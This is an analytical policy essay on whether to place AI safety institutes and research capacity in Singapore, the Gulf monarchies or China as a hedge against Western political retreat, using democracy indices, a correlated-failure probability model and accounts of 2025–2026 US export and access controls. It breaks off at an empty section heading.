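# Placing AI safety capacity in non-democratic or differently aligned states as a political hedge

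## What the proposal is and what it would protect against

Most AI safety capacity is in Western democracies. The proposal is to place some of it in states whose politics move differently, so that a single political shock does not remove all of it. AI safety capacity means the staff, institutions, computing power, model access, legal powers and money used to find and reduce serious risks from advanced AI. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyber-attacks and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A political shock is a change of government or policy that quickly cuts, redirects or closes safety capacity. The candidate host states are Singapore, three Gulf monarchies (the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar) and China.

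### The parts of safety capacity

Some parts of AI safety capacity are easier to move or copy abroad than others. Private money is the easiest to move, while a government budget stays with the legislature that approved it. Staff can move, but a researcher who leaves London for Singapore reduces capacity in London, and only training or hiring new people adds to the total. Test methods, software and published findings cost almost nothing to copy. Whole institutions are harder to copy, because a second institute can run the same tests but cannot reproduce the first one's standing with its own government. The UK's institute works with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, and a sister body abroad would start with none of those partners.

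Anyone with enough money can build another data centre, but the best chips are mostly American designs, and exporting them to many destinations requires a US licence. The US Department of Commerce has authorised two companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each. A laboratory in Abu Dhabi that runs on such chips still depends on the US government.

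Access to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, depends on the companies that build them. The US government's testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers. A developer could sign a similar agreement with an institute elsewhere if the developer's home government did not object. The institute would not need an agreement to use open-weight models, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download.

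A regulator's right to inspect a company, or a company's duty to report an accident, exists only under the law of the state that created it. Another state would have to pass its own version and could apply it only to firms within its reach. A safety body may lack a firm legal basis even in its own country. The American centre still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

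### The retreat of 2025

A second site looks useful because the US, the UK and the G7 gave AI safety less weight over about five months in 2025. In February the US and the UK refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Days later the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists its new duties, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation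 of American technologies by foreign governments". *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the G7 leaders' statement on AI, issued the same month, does not contain the word "safety". Two years earlier the G7 had produced a code of conduct that covered self-replicating models and tests for biological threats.

It is less clear how much capacity was lost along with the words. Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and the government gave it a new team on criminal misuse at the same time. Commentators disagreed about the American change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old core mission continuing under a new name, while Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

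Events since then suggest a real loss in the US. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the post (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). These are signs of weakness more than of changed purpose, so they do not quite prove Carvao right, but they do show that an institute can continue to exist and lose much of its use to outsiders. The British renaming narrowed that institute's remit but did not directly cause a comparable loss, and the core of its testing work stayed in place.

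### What a hedge is, and what people confuse with it

A hedge against Western political shocks would be AI safety capacity outside the West that is likely to keep working when Western capacity fails. It would have to be funded every year, even though it might never be needed, and would look somewhat wasteful in years when nothing goes wrong.

Relocation, unlike adding a second site, means leaving the first one or shrinking it to supply the new one. If a group moves its thirty researchers from Washington to Singapore and hires no replacements, it has swapped American political risk for Singaporean political risk. That may be a good swap, but the group still has only one site, so it hasn't spread its risk.

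Coverage means having safety capacity close to a country's own AI developers. Chinese companies build advanced models, and somebody has to test those models in Chinese, with an understanding of how Chinese users and firms deploy them. This testing would be just as useful if every Western government were certain to keep funding safety work, so its benefits are not evidence that the hedge works. They may well be a better reason to spend the money than the hedge is.

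Bridge-building means providing a place where researchers and officials from rival states can meet. Kraus lists the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a government-backed effort at scientific agreement, among the exceptions to the retreat of 2025. Bridge-building is most valuable when both sides have working safety capacity, whereas a hedge is most valuable when one side's capacity has collapsed.

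One office can serve several of these purposes. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether funders would still pay for the office if Western support were guaranteed. If they would, they are paying for coverage or a bridge, and any hedging value is an added benefit.

### Non-democratic and differently aligned states

The proposal conflates two properties of a host state. A non-democratic state is one whose voters cannot in practice remove their rulers through free and fair elections. A differently aligned state is one outside the Western political and security camp, or only partly in it, whatever its form of government. States often have one property without the other. Türkiye belongs to NATO and has an autocratic government by most measures. Brazil belongs to the BRICS group alongside China and Russia, and its democracy scores slightly higher than the UK's on one of the main indices.

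That index comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem data to sort states into four types. Liberal democracies have free elections and strong legal and parliamentary checks on the executive. Electoral democracies also have free elections, but weaker checks. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair, and closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the executive. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with the strength of the checks.

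Freedom House, an American non-profit, measures the rights that individuals actually enjoy. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives a score out of 100, the sum of 25 indicators worth up to four points each. Both organisations' latest ratings cover 2025. The table's last column is a judgement about security and technology ties and comes from neither index.

| State | V-Dem regime type | Liberal Democracy Index | Freedom House | Relation to the Western camp |
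|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | 0.36 | 48, Partly Free | US security partner without an alliance treaty; close trade with China |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 0.09 | 25, Not Free | Hosts a major US air base |
| UAE | Closed autocracy | 0.08 | 18, Not Free | US security partner; buys US chips under licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 | 9, Not Free | US security partner; buys US chips under licence |
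| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 | 9, Not Free | Outside it, and the main US rival |
| United States, for comparison | Electoral democracy | 0.57 | 81, Free | Its leading member |

The indices agree that the Gulf states and China are non-democratic. Seven hereditary rulers hold all authority in the UAE (Freedom House, *United Arab Emirates*, 2026), an emir holds it in Qatar (Freedom House, *Qatar*, 2026), and Saudi Arabia elects no national officials (Freedom House, *Saudi Arabia*). But the Gulf states are much closer to Washington than to Beijing, so they are non-democratic without being differently aligned. China is the only candidate that is clearly both non-democratic and outside the Western camp.

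Raters disagree about how to classify Singapore. The Economist Intelligence Unit, which publishes a third index, ranked it 68th in the world for 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). Democracy Without Borders reported that the same index counts 80 full and flawed democracies, so Singapore falls among the flawed ones. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy and does not mark it as a borderline case.

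Part of the explanation is what each index weighs. V-Dem gives Singapore a poor 0.43 for electoral democracy but 0.77 for legal and institutional checks, level with the United States (0.75) within the margins of error. Freedom House's *Singapore* (2026) rates the courts much lower, giving one point out of four for judicial independence. That disagreement matters to anyone who plans to open an office there and wants to know how a judge would handle a dispute with a ministry. Singapore is best treated as borderline under the definition used above. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and Freedom House gives two points out of four for the opposition's realistic chance of gaining support or power through elections.

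A hedge needs a host whose politics move separately from Washington's, which depends at least as much on alignment as on regime type. If that were the only requirement, Brazil, a democracy, would be a candidate, and the drawbacks of working under an autocracy would not arise. The case for non-democratic hosts therefore needs another reason, such as rulers who do not change with elections, or money, chips and developers that are already there.

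### Three forms of placement

Safety capacity in a host state can take different forms, each exposed to different dangers. One is the host government's own institute, which foreigners can support with training, shared test methods and joint exercises but do not run. A budget cut in Washington or London cannot close it, but the host government can close it or rewrite its remit. The British and American governments rewrote the remits of their own institutes in 2025.

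Another form is a foreign branch, where a Western research group or university opens an office and sends some of its own people. The branch keeps the parent's standards and publication habits, but also its vulnerabilities, because money, employment law, sanctions and export rules all affect it through the head office. Unless the branch has its own funds, legal identity and access to models, a shock in the parent's home country will affect it a few months later.

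Supporters can also fund independent local groups, such as a university team or a small non-profit. These groups know the local language and companies, and they may outlast any particular foreign partner. However, their foreign funding can stop quickly when politics change in the donor country. The US government cancelled most of its foreign aid programmes in 2025, and European governments cut their funding for democracy work abroad, as Freedom House notes. Those budgets did not pay for AI safety, but safety funding could be cut in the same way. The host government may also allow these groups little independence. Freedom House gives the UAE zero points out of four, and Singapore one, for the freedom of non-governmental organisations, especially those working on human rights and governance.

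### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the proposal depends on four claims. Each can fail separately, and the consequences of failure are different.

1. Western shocks come together. A political turn in one capital weakens safety capacity in several. The British, American and G7 changes of 2025 are the main evidence, and Kraus attributes much of the shift to the change of US administration. The best reply is that the British institute went on with its core work while its American counterpart faltered. If Western institutes fail separately, then a second site in Ottawa or Tokyo is already a hedge, and a much cheaper one.

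2. The candidates' politics move separately. Co-movement, the tendency of two states' policies towards AI safety to fail or recover together, must be low. None of the candidates has rulers who regularly lose office at an election, which removes one familiar source of shocks. But Kraus also blames geopolitical competition, industry pressure and the growing profits from AI, and notes that France turned against rules for general-purpose AI in late 2023, well before Donald Trump's return to office. Those pressures do not stop at the edge of the Western camp. If they drive policy in Abu Dhabi and Beijing as well, the second holding falls with the first.

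3. Capacity placed there would survive and be usable. Survival depends on host risk, the chance that the host state's own decisions or troubles destroy the capacity, whatever happens in the West. Autocracy does not guarantee a steady host. Of the countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, more than 85 per cent were still Free twenty years later, against 71 per cent of the Not Free countries that kept their status and fewer than half of the Partly Free ones, the group to which Singapore belongs. These figures describe political systems and say nothing directly about AI policy, and Singapore itself has been unusually stable. Usability is the chance that the surviving capacity can still do its work and be believed and acted on by those who need it. An institute that has lost its models, its chips or its audience has survived in a sense that helps nobody. A simple probability model can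 show how low co-movement and host risk must be, and how high usability, before a second site is worth having.

4. The costs do not outweigh the gain. A host government may control what researchers study and publish. Dangerous knowledge may leak, or the host may turn it to surveillance or weapons. Other countries may reject findings from an institute under an autocratic government, and the host may mean something else by "safety" in the first place. There is also the ordinary cost of what the same effort could do at home. The bill before the House Science Committee (2026) would oblige the Secretary of Commerce to establish a testing centre by law, inside the national standards agency. A statute would not protect the centre from a hostile Congress or a starved budget, but it would make abolition by a single department harder, and it would carry none of the risks of working under a foreign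 autocracy.

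## When a second location lowers the risk: the arithmetic

A second site works as a hedge only if it survives the shock that destroys the first. A short formula gives the chance of that from how risky each site is and how strongly the two tend to fail together. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them, and show only which way the answer moves and how easily it changes.

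### The chance that both sites fail

A site fails if it loses its safety capacity within a fixed period, say four years. Let p₁ be the chance that the first site fails and p₂ the chance that the second does. For a second site in a host state, p₂ includes both host risk and any failure that spreads from the West, for example if Washington stops licensing the chips.

If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is p₁ times p₂. Political failures are often related, however, and the correlation ρ (rho) measures that relationship. It is zero when one site's failure gives no information about the other's, positive when the sites tend to fail together, and negative when one tends to survive if the other fails.

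To get the formula, write 1 for a site that fails and 0 for a site that survives. The average value for the first site is p₁, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(p₁(1−p₁)). If we multiply the two sites' values, the product is 1 only when both fail, so the average of the product is the chance of joint failure. Subtracting p₁p₂ from that average gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives ρ. Rearranged, this becomes:

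P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the chance that both failures would occur if they were unrelated. The second is the extra risk from their tendency to occur together. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) calls this the Lucas model and notes that p₁, p₂ and ρ fully determine the chance that two yes-or-no events both occur.

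The two failure chances limit the possible values of ρ. The sites can't fail together more often than the safer one fails, so the maximum ρ is below 1 whenever p₁ and p₂ differ. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues give the case of failure chances of 0.3 and 0.2, where ρ = −1 would produce an impossible probability of −0.123, and ρ must lie between −0.327 and 0.763. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) contains a proof of the general limits. For chances of 0.30 and 0.45, the pair used below, the maximum is about 0.72. At that value, the host fails every time the Western site does, so it gives no protection.

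### A riskier site can be the better hedge

Suppose a single Western site fails with chance 0.30, and a second Western site is added with the same failure chance and a correlation of 0.6 between the two failures. The chance of losing both is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216, so the second site removes a little over a quarter of the risk.

Now suppose they put the second site in a host state instead. The host's chance of failure is higher, at 0.45, but its politics have little to do with the West's, so ρ is only 0.1. The chance of losing both sites is 0.135 + 0.1 × 0.228, or about 0.158. The host is still the better hedge, even though it is 50% more likely to fail than the second Western site.

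If the first site has already failed, the second Western site fails 72 per cent of the time (0.216 divided by 0.30), although its overall failure rate is only 30 per cent. The host in that case fails 53 per cent of the time, not much above its overall rate of 45 per cent.

Investors use the same reasoning. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) describes a security that loses money only if two bonds both default, each with a 10 per cent chance. The security defaults 1 per cent of the time if the bonds are uncorrelated and 10 per cent of the time if they are perfectly correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the idea to AI safety techniques. Ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion cases, but ten perfectly correlated ones would be no better than one. Dung and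 Mai conclude that researchers should often give priority to a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

### How the advantage disappears

Modest changes to the numbers in the worked example can remove the host's lead. The table also includes usability, u, which is 1 when surviving capacity is certain to be usable.

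| Second site | p₂ | ρ | u | Chance of nothing usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.30 |
| Western | 0.30 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.216 |
| Host, as above | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.158 |
| Host with more co-movement | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.249 |
| Host with more risk | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.202 |
| Host with doubtful usability | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.229 |

The host beats the second Western site only if its correlation with the West is below about 0.36. Whether any candidate meets that condition depends on real politics. The threshold also depends on the assumed correlation of 0.6 between the two Western sites. If that correlation were only 0.3, the chance of losing both Western sites would be 0.153, and the host would already be slightly worse. A correlation that low is a serious possibility, given how differently the British and American institutes have fared since 2025.

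A higher risk of failure at the host weakens the hedge less than one might expect. With ρ at 0.1, the host can be twice as likely to fail as a Western site and still be a slightly better choice, and it loses this advantage only when p₂ reaches about 0.65. An unreliable host can therefore be a reasonable hedge if the causes of its failure are largely unrelated to those that would affect a Western site.

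Usability matters only when the Western site has failed and the host site has survived, which has a probability of 0.30 − 0.158 = 0.142. The surviving site is unusable in a share 1−u of those cases. The probability of having no usable site is therefore 0.158 + 0.142(1−u), which exceeds the Western pair's 0.216 when u is below about 0.59.

That comparison slightly favors the second Western site, because it assumes that a surviving Western site is always usable. If the second Western site were usable nine times out of ten, the host would need a usability of only about 0.53. Compared with having no second site, the host lowers the risk at any usability above zero, as long as placing capacity there costs nothing and does no harm.

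### Counting the harm

Placement does cost something, and it may do harm. Let L be the loss from having no usable safety capacity when people need it. Let H be the expected harm from the placement itself, such as dangerous knowledge leaking or test methods helping a security service. Let K be the ordinary cost, including whatever good the same money would have done elsewhere. Compared with a single Western site, there is a net gain if:

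u·(p₁ − P(both fail))·L > H + K

With the worked numbers and a usability of 0.8, the left side comes to about 0.114L, so harm and cost together must be less than about 11 per cent of the loss that the hedge is meant to prevent. The test is much stricter when the alternative is a second Western site, which gives protection worth 0.084L. The host provides only 0.030L more protection than that site, so its extra harm and cost must total less than 0.030L.

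A leak can also happen in any period, including the 70 per cent in which the Western site is healthy, whereas the hedge helps in about one period in seven. A moderate harm that is nearly certain can therefore outweigh protection against a much larger loss.

A second site could even make the Western site less safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan made a similar argument about guards at nuclear facilities in 2004, and Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains it with aircraft engines. Extra engines make it less likely that a plane loses all power, but more likely that one catches fire and brings the plane down. People may also make less effort when they know someone else is on duty. When Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guarded facility in which more recruits brought in more infiltrators, security rose at first, then fell before reaching its target.

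Something similar could happen to AI safety capacity. A legislature might cut a group's funds after learning that it works in China, or a finance ministry might treat the foreign site as a reason to shrink the one at home. If the placement raised the Western site's failure chance from 0.30 to 0.35, with usability at 0.8, the chance of having nothing usable would rise from 0.186 to 0.215, almost the same as for the Western pair.

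Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's argument was a warning and didn't prove that adding guards fails. In one of Sagan's models, each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worthless. Bunn instead multiplied the other guards' effectiveness by 0.85 for each new guard, and the collapse disappeared. With a multiplier of 0.95, a larger force became almost fully effective. The rise from 0.30 to 0.35 above is a similar guess, and a smaller rise would leave the host ahead. But somebody has to make the guess before opening the office, because leaving it out means assuming the effect is zero.

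### Splitting a team

So far the second site has been an addition to the first. If its supporters have a fixed budget, they have to split it between the sites, and each site may be too small to work well. Every site needs its own managers, lawyers, computing and security arrangements, whatever its size. Some procedures also need a minimum number of people. Bunn mentions the rule that no one handles a nuclear weapon alone, which a very small group may be unable to follow.

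Research groups may also have a minimum useful size. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) compared the size of British university groups with their scores in the 2008 national research assessment. In their model, quality per head rises with group size up to a breakpoint, then levels off or rises more slowly. They attribute the rise to the number of pairs of colleagues who can work together. A team of thirty has 435 such pairs, while two separate teams of fifteen have 210 between them. They put the critical mass, below which a group is vulnerable in the long run, at half the breakpoint.

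Kenna and Berche estimate that a viable research group needs about 13 people in physics and about 12 or 13 in politics and international studies. For computer science they found three possible minimums, about 6, 16 and 25, which they take as a sign that the field contains several different kinds of work. Two teams of fifteen would be viable by the physics standard but too small by two of the three computer science estimates. A foreign branch of six would barely meet the lowest one.

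These figures are a weak guide to AI safety institutes, which are not university departments. *Academic research groups* (2015), a follow-up to the same work, acknowledges that several analyses based on citation counts found no critical mass at all. Concentration isn't always better in the model either, because moving a few people from a large group to a medium-sized one raises the total output. A big Western institute could therefore lose little by strengthening a foreign partner that is already viable, but starting a tiny one is a poor choice.

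Small size can also undermine the hedge if small teams are easier to close. Suppose that dividing one Western team raises the chance of failure at home from 0.30 to 0.40 and gives the foreign half a 0.55 chance of failure, with ρ still at 0.1. The chance that both halves fail is then 0.244, compared with 0.30 for the undivided team. But if usability is below about 0.64, dividing the team leaves a greater chance of having nothing usable than keeping it together at home.

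### Estimating the correlation from a few events

The ranking of the sites depends heavily on ρ, and there is very little data for estimating it. Suppose the Western site failed in three of ten periods and the host in four. If both failed in the same period once, the estimate of ρ would be −0.09, which would make the host an excellent hedge. If that happened twice, the estimate would be 0.36, about where the host lost its advantage in the worked example. Ten four-year periods would span forty years, but the first AI safety institutes date from November 2023.

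Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. If the renaming of the British institute in 2025 was a failure, London and Washington failed together. If it wasn't, because the core of the testing continued, the events of that year are evidence that they fail separately.

Banks face a milder version of the problem, since defaults are rare and banks need to know how likely borrowers are to default together. Düllmann, Küll and Kunisch (2008), in *Estimating asset correlations from stock prices or default rates*, note that the records often contain only ten to twenty yearly observations. A longer record isn't always better, because a change such as a new bankruptcy law can make early years a poor guide to later ones. In simulations where they knew the true correlation, Düllmann and colleagues found that estimates from default rates tend to be too low. Among the published estimates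 they review, two studies of German company defaults give ranges of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent and 1 to 14 per cent, while a study of American share prices gives 10 to 26 per cent. The companies differ, so bias cannot explain the whole gap, but they consider it an important part. A similar bias in political data would make second sites look like better hedges than they are.

There are partial remedies. Gordy and Heitfield (2010), in *Small-Sample Estimation of Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, also found large biases in samples of realistic size, and showed that assuming some common structure across groups of borrowers makes the estimates much better. A political analyst could similarly pool data from the Gulf states, though this helps only if the states are alike. Düllmann and colleagues got more accurate estimates from share prices than from defaults, partly because there are so many more share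 prices. Budgets or diplomatic votes might serve the same purpose for governments, but using them means assuming that they move together for the same reasons that institutes close at the same time.

It is more honest to use ranges, and Miralles-Dolz and colleagues show how to carry them through the formula by calculating the lowest and highest results. If the first Western site's failure chance stays at 0.30, while the host's ranges from 0.35 to 0.60 and its correlation with the first site from 0 to 0.4, the chance of losing both sites is between 0.105 and 0.270. If the second site is also Western, with a failure chance of 0.30 and a correlation between 0.3 and 0.9, the range is 0.153 to 0.279. These ranges overlap so much that we can't use the formula to tell which second site is better until someone narrows down the correlations.

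Overconfidence about correlation has been expensive before. Coval and colleagues argue that many securities sold as almost riskless before the financial crisis could have earned their ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily sure of their estimates of default risk and correlation. Modest errors in those estimates were enough to give a top-rated security a real chance of default.

### Failures that cluster in a crisis

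A correlation measured over many years can also be low even if the sites would fail together in the worst year. Stock markets behave somewhat like this. *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets* (Longin and Solnik, 2000) reports a correlation of 0.52 between monthly returns in the American and British markets from 1959 to 1996. For losses beyond about 10 per cent the correlation was 0.68, and for gains of that size it was only 0.19. An investor who relied on the overall figure would have had less protection in a crash than expected.

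This pattern is easy to find where it doesn't exist. Longin and Solnik show that if two markets have a constant correlation of 0.50, splitting the months by how far the American market moved gives a correlation of 0.21 in the calm half and 0.62 in the turbulent half. Anyone who compares dramatic political years with quiet ones could make the same mistake. After allowing for this effect, Longin and Solnik still found excess correlation for large losses, but not for large gains.

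Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a major crisis, such as a war between the United States and China, that would destroy both the Western and host AI safety sites. Otherwise the sites fail independently, at rates that keep their overall chances of failure at 0.30 and 0.45 respectively. The overall correlation is then only about 0.09, and the chance of losing both sites is 0.155. Both figures are slightly lower than in the worked example, even though the hedge always fails in the crisis.

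If every joint failure does the same damage, this host reduces expected damage by 28 per cent compared with the Western pair. But people may need safety capacity most during the crisis. If losing all of it at that point does ten times as much damage, and the crisis would also destroy the Western pair, the reduction is only 9 per cent. The host could still be worth paying for if a funder mainly fears a hostile election result in the West, but it would help very little if the main fear is the war.

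## Whether non-democratic politics move independently of Western politics

Voters can't replace the government that supports a safety institute in Abu Dhabi or Beijing, but that government's policy may still be unsteady or depend on Washington's. Steadiness affects p₂, the chance that the host site fails, while independence affects ρ, the tendency of the two sites to fail together. Economists have studied steadiness in some detail. Evidence on independence comes mostly from what a host needs from the United States to do any safety work.

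### Autocracies change course more

Elections replace a democracy's leaders every few years, but a new leader usually needs a legislature, courts or coalition partners to go along with a policy reversal. An autocrat may rule for decades and need hardly anyone's agreement, so a policy can stay fixed for years and then change suddenly. Suppose each decision-maker independently has a 20 per cent chance of turning against safety work in a given period. The chance that the work ends is 20 per cent under a lone ruler, about 10 per cent if two of three people must agree to end it, and under 1 per cent if all three must. Requiring agreement protects the work less when the three think alike, as they may in a ruling party or a disciplined parliamentary majority.

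Dutt and Mobarak (2016), in *Democracy and policy stability*, modelled how democracy affects policy stability and tested the model by measuring how much countries' fiscal and trade policies varied over time. They found significantly more stable policies in democracies, whether they compared countries with each other, matched similar ones or followed the same ones over time. Because stable policies might help democracy survive, they also looked at countries whose political institutions go back centuries, to colonial rule or religion. Dutt explains in *Does Democracy Help or Hinder Growth?* (INSEAD Knowledge) that today's budgets cannot have shaped institutions that old.

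Economic growth shows a similar pattern. Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, and more from year to year within each autocracy. They also found that both the best and the worst performers are more likely to be autocracies. The blog post *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth* cites their paper for a variance 4.5 times as large in dictatorships, or a standard deviation a little over twice as large.

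In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple estimated democracy's effect on the volatility of economic growth in each decade from 1960 to 2019, with 98 countries in the first decade and 151 in the last. They measured volatility as the standard deviation of a country's annual growth rates within a decade. After they controlled for geography, religion, legal origins and population density, democracy lowered volatility in every decade, by 0.19 to 0.54 of the spread across countries. In the 2010s, the reduction was about 1.3 percentage points. When they excluded rich countries, the estimates had the same sign, but several were no longer statistically significant.

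These results are a rough guide to the candidate states. Millemaci and colleagues count a country as democratic only if it stayed democratic for the whole decade, and as non-democratic otherwise, even if it had a coup or revolution halfway through. That probably makes settled autocracies such as the UAE look more volatile than they are. Growth in the Gulf also follows the oil price, which has little to do with how often rulers change policy. Fiscal policy is more relevant because an institute depends on its budget, but AI safety policy is too new for anyone to have compared it across regimes in this way.

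A funder also chooses its host rather than drawing one at random. Dutt warns that countries hoping for a Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, may get a Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator who ruled Zaire. But a funder choosing today already knows that Singapore got Lee, and the Gulf monarchies have long records too. A good record gives some reassurance about the present rulers, but rather less about their successors.

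If the candidates resemble other autocracies, the research is a reason to raise p₂ but not ρ, because a ruler who changes course for local reasons is equally likely to do so whether or not US politics favors AI safety. In the worked example, a host of that kind could be fairly unreliable and still be useful as a hedge.

American AI policy has been less steady than the research on democracies would suggest. Much of it comes from the executive branch without a vote in Congress, so the people who would normally slow a reversal have little say. In June 2026, other countries saw such a policy change quickly.

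### Eighteen days without the best American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic, a leading American AI company, that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both had strong hacking abilities, though Fable 5 had extra safeguards against misuse. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the requirement covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could not comply without switching both models off for all customers. Its older models stayed available.

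An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw a continuation of an older dispute. Anthropic had refused to sell the Pentagon models for "any lawful purpose" without exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk".

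On 26 June the Commerce Department dropped Mythos 5's licence requirement for approved organisations and their foreign staff, as the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) shows. The approved organisations were all American. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

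Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. The restrictions also reached AI safety institutes outside the United States, including the British one, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch. The order did not distinguish between allies, partners and rivals, so a differently aligned host such as Singapore or Saudi Arabia offered no more protection from this kind of failure than an ally such as Britain.

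Eighteen days could cover the whole period in which an institute tests a model before release, though it would be only a nuisance to a long research project. The government continued to influence releases after the controls ended. At its request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and opened it widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the result as licensing in all but name. The administration completed a framework for frontier models in August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

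Companies can also withhold access themselves. In September Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although similar American bodies received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra shortly before. Anthropic's reasons are not public, and British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift. If the UK can lose access after years of joint work, a new institute in a non-democratic state should expect at least as much trouble getting it.

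The University of Surrey has proposed that governments guarantee each other access by agreement instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee would help, but only as far as the US government kept to it. An executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence.

### Chips, money and rivalry

American chip rules create a similar dependence, but they treat the candidate states differently. In July 2026 the Commerce Department exempted the UAE's government and a list of approved companies from licence requirements for advanced chips, while everyone else in the country still needs a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). In November it added a licence requirement for Singapore, with an exception for users headquartered in the United States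 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An American group's branch in Singapore can therefore get chips more easily than a Singaporean institute.

Dependence on Washington raises p₂ in any case, but it raises ρ only if Washington cuts off the host at the same time as it damages safety work at home. In 2025 it did nearly the opposite. In May the Trump administration stopped enforcing worldwide limits on chip exports and agreed a technology partnership with the UAE, shortly before it narrowed the American testing centre's remit. A government that wants fewer rules at home may well want to sell more chips abroad. If that pattern held, American politics could expand Gulf computing power just as American safety capacity shrank.

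Reliance on the same Western donors could also cause sites in different countries to lose funding together. Private money for AI safety comes largely from a small number of Western donors, and one who funds offices in both Washington and Singapore might have to cut both after a stock market crash or a hostile investigation. An election alone would not necessarily have this effect, because donors can keep giving after a government cuts its budget, and some would probably give more. An institute funded by its host government does not depend on these donors.

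Rivalry between the United States and China could make their policies move together even though their domestic politics have little in common. Suppose both governments require three months of testing before a company may release a powerful model. If Washington drops the requirement, American companies can release their models sooner, and Chinese companies have a strong argument that Beijing should drop it too. An article in War on the Rocks points out that Chinese models are cheaper and close to the frontier, so each unpredictable pause in American access pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models. The risk of losing these customers makes an American safety restriction harder to keep.

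*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes how the competition spreads beyond the two rivals. Governments that fear depending on other countries want domestic control of chips, data, energy and talent, and they favour national security and domestic companies over cooperation. France used the Paris summit to promote the French developer Mistral AI and promised investors simpler European rules. Saudi Arabia is paying for power plants to run AI. On this account, a host state can copy Washington's priorities even if it has no particular liking for Washington.

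The pressure can also strengthen safety policy. A government that wants control over its own AI has a reason to build a testing institute it can trust, and China might gain standing abroad by looking responsible while the United States retreats. Successful talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could lead both governments to tighten their rules at once. Their policies would still be moving together, but each site's chance of failure would fall.

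### Who could leave the United States

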